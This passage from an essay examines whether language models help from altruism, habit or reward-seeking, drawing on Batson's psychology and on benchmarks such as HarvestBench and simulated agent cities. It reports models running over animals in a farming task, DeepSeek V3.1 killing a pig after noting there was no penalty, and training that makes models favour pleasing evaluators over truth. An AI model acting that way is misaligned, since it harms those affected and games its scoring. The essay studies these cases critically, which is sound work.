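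The helper could also be the persona the model has taken on. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%. An irrelevant passage of the same length had no such effect. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the bullet points changed the character from a moral agent into a driver following operating instructions.

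People also change with their surroundings, as the students did when Batson's group put a mirror in the room. But a student who ignores a beggar on the way to the nursing home remembers it and may be ashamed when she arrives. In HarvestBench, a fresh copy of the model made each decision with no memory of the earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Terra crushed some hay bales because they were "safe to flatten" and steered around others to avoid damaging them.

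In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 54 people with 104 agents, each prompted with an age, income, personality and level of altruism. Altruistic tendency was the best predictor of willingness to help among both the people and GPT-4o's agents. For the people, this result links a questionnaire to a trait they had before they filled it in, whereas for the agents it shows that GPT-4o acts more altruistically when told in a prompt that it is altruistic. Ma, who also assigned personas to models in dictator games, found that giving a model a human-like identity did not make it behave like a human, so these personas are not a substitute for human participants.

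Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, put 225 copies of a model in a simulated city. Each copy could move between nine districts with room for 50 residents each. Its satisfaction peaked at 1 when a district was half full and fell more slowly above that point than below it:

satisfaction = 2 × density, up to a density of 0.5

satisfaction = 1.5 − density, above 0.5

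Suppose an agent leaves a district with 20 residents for one with 29:

the agent: 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10

the 19 it leaves behind: 19 × (0.76 − 0.80) = −0.76

the 29 it joins: 29 × (0.90 − 0.92) = −0.58

total: −1.24

The move benefits the agent but makes everyone else in the two districts worse off and lowers the city's total satisfaction. Li and colleagues call models such as o3-mini "Adaptive Egoists" because they mostly acted in their own interest until a shared message board encouraged them not to. They call Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models "Altruistic Optimizers" because they put the city's interests ahead of their own.

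These labels imply more about motives than the study shows. Satisfaction here is only a number in a formula, and the researchers told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the city's, so the labels may describe how each model balances two instructions. Even if the labels do describe motives, putting the city first would be closer to what Batson calls collectivism than to altruism. The comparison also involves only six models, although each society had 225 agents.

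### Helping without a goal

Habitual helping falls outside Batson's scheme because it has no goal. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe a second kind that doesn't need a goal, Pavlovian helping, in which a cue sets off a response directly, whether or not the response achieves anything. For example, a stranger may turn towards a crying baby before deciding to do anything.

Psychologists can tell habit from goal-directed action by making the outcome worthless. They train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat its fill, and see whether it keeps pressing. In a similar test for a model, a user might ask it to translate forty letters for a visa application, then mention after the tenth that the visa has arrived. If the model's goal is to help, it should ask whether the user still needs the rest. If it translates the remaining thirty anyway, it may be acting from habit or taking the original request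 literally.

A researcher could look for something like a Pavlovian response by giving a model a cue that usually signals a need for help, in a context where that need is absent. For example, a user might ask for help punctuating a song in which the singer can't face another day. A model that replies with a crisis hotline may be reacting only to the words, though a cautious model that cared about the user might do the same. The comparison with animals is also loose, because Pavlovian responses build on inborn reactions. A model has none, and the nearest equivalent is whatever it picked up in pre-training.

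Another test of habit works less well on models than on people. The student who visits the nursing home from habit should eventually stop if the visits bring no reward. A released version of a model normally has fixed weights, so unrewarded conversations won't weaken its habits, and its continued help is no evidence that it is pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. Resuming training without rewarding help could weaken a habit, but it could also weaken real concern.

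HarvestBench provides some evidence that models' moral behaviour is more than habit. When morality counted, the share of animals Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over was 4.5% if it could reason before answering and 94.3% if it could not. A simple habit of sparing animals should have survived without reasoning, and if the model had any habit here, it was to carry on with the job.

But a model that reasons about its choice may still have a goal other than the animal's welfare. In the passages that Brazilek and colleagues quote, models reasoned from the scoring rule to the animal, and when the prompt didn't mention morality, DeepSeek V3.1 killed a pig after noting that there was no penalty. They say that a model could reason this way because it is pursuing points or because the rule prompted it to consider consequences. A model might also write out moral reasoning from habit, if training rewarded answers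 that contained it.

### Concern that began with rewards

Suppose training did give a model a desire for users' welfare. Piccinini and Schulz hold that a desire can be altruistic even if rewards produced it. Their view is attractive because otherwise hardly anyone would count as altruistic. Parents may love their children because such love helped their ancestors' genes survive, and many people learned kindness from praise.

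The main objection to applying this to someone is that their desire may still be a means to the reward. A boy who shares his toys for praise and a boy who has come to care about his friends behave the same way until the praise stops. A released model no longer receives the reward, but its beliefs may not reflect that, so a researcher has to change what it believes about its grader.

A different argument applies more strongly to models. Graders can't observe a user's welfare, so they reward answers that look good for the user. A model trained this way may come to want users to be satisfied, which differs from wanting them to be well. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that training models to match users' beliefs has led them to prefer answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones. A desire for satisfied users isn't altruistic even on Piccinini and Schulz's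 generous view, since the frightened painter might have been delighted to hear that the paintings really were prophetic. A model's history of rewards is therefore a reason to check what it cares about.

### Imitation and moral reasoning

A model could also reproduce the moral language in its training data without responding to the reasons behind it. May and his co-authors distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). Most existing tests measure performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that these tests focus on whether models match human judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise them for relying on ready-made scenarios and on verdicts instead of reasoning.

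May and his co-authors propose testing moral competence by changing details of a scenario, some of which matter morally and some of which don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added but not when the day changes. May doesn't think current models are morally competent, but says future ones might be.

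Competence is separate from motive, however. A swindler who preys on lonely people knows exactly what matters to them. The two-year-olds who calmed down when an adult got help could not have explained any moral consideration, but they may have wanted the adult to be all right. Still, someone who cares about a person has to notice what affects that person. If a model's help depends on the day of the week but not on whether the user's father has just died, the model is probably not aiming at the user's welfare. A model whose help depends on the death and not on the day may care about the user, or may only know what a caring person would do.
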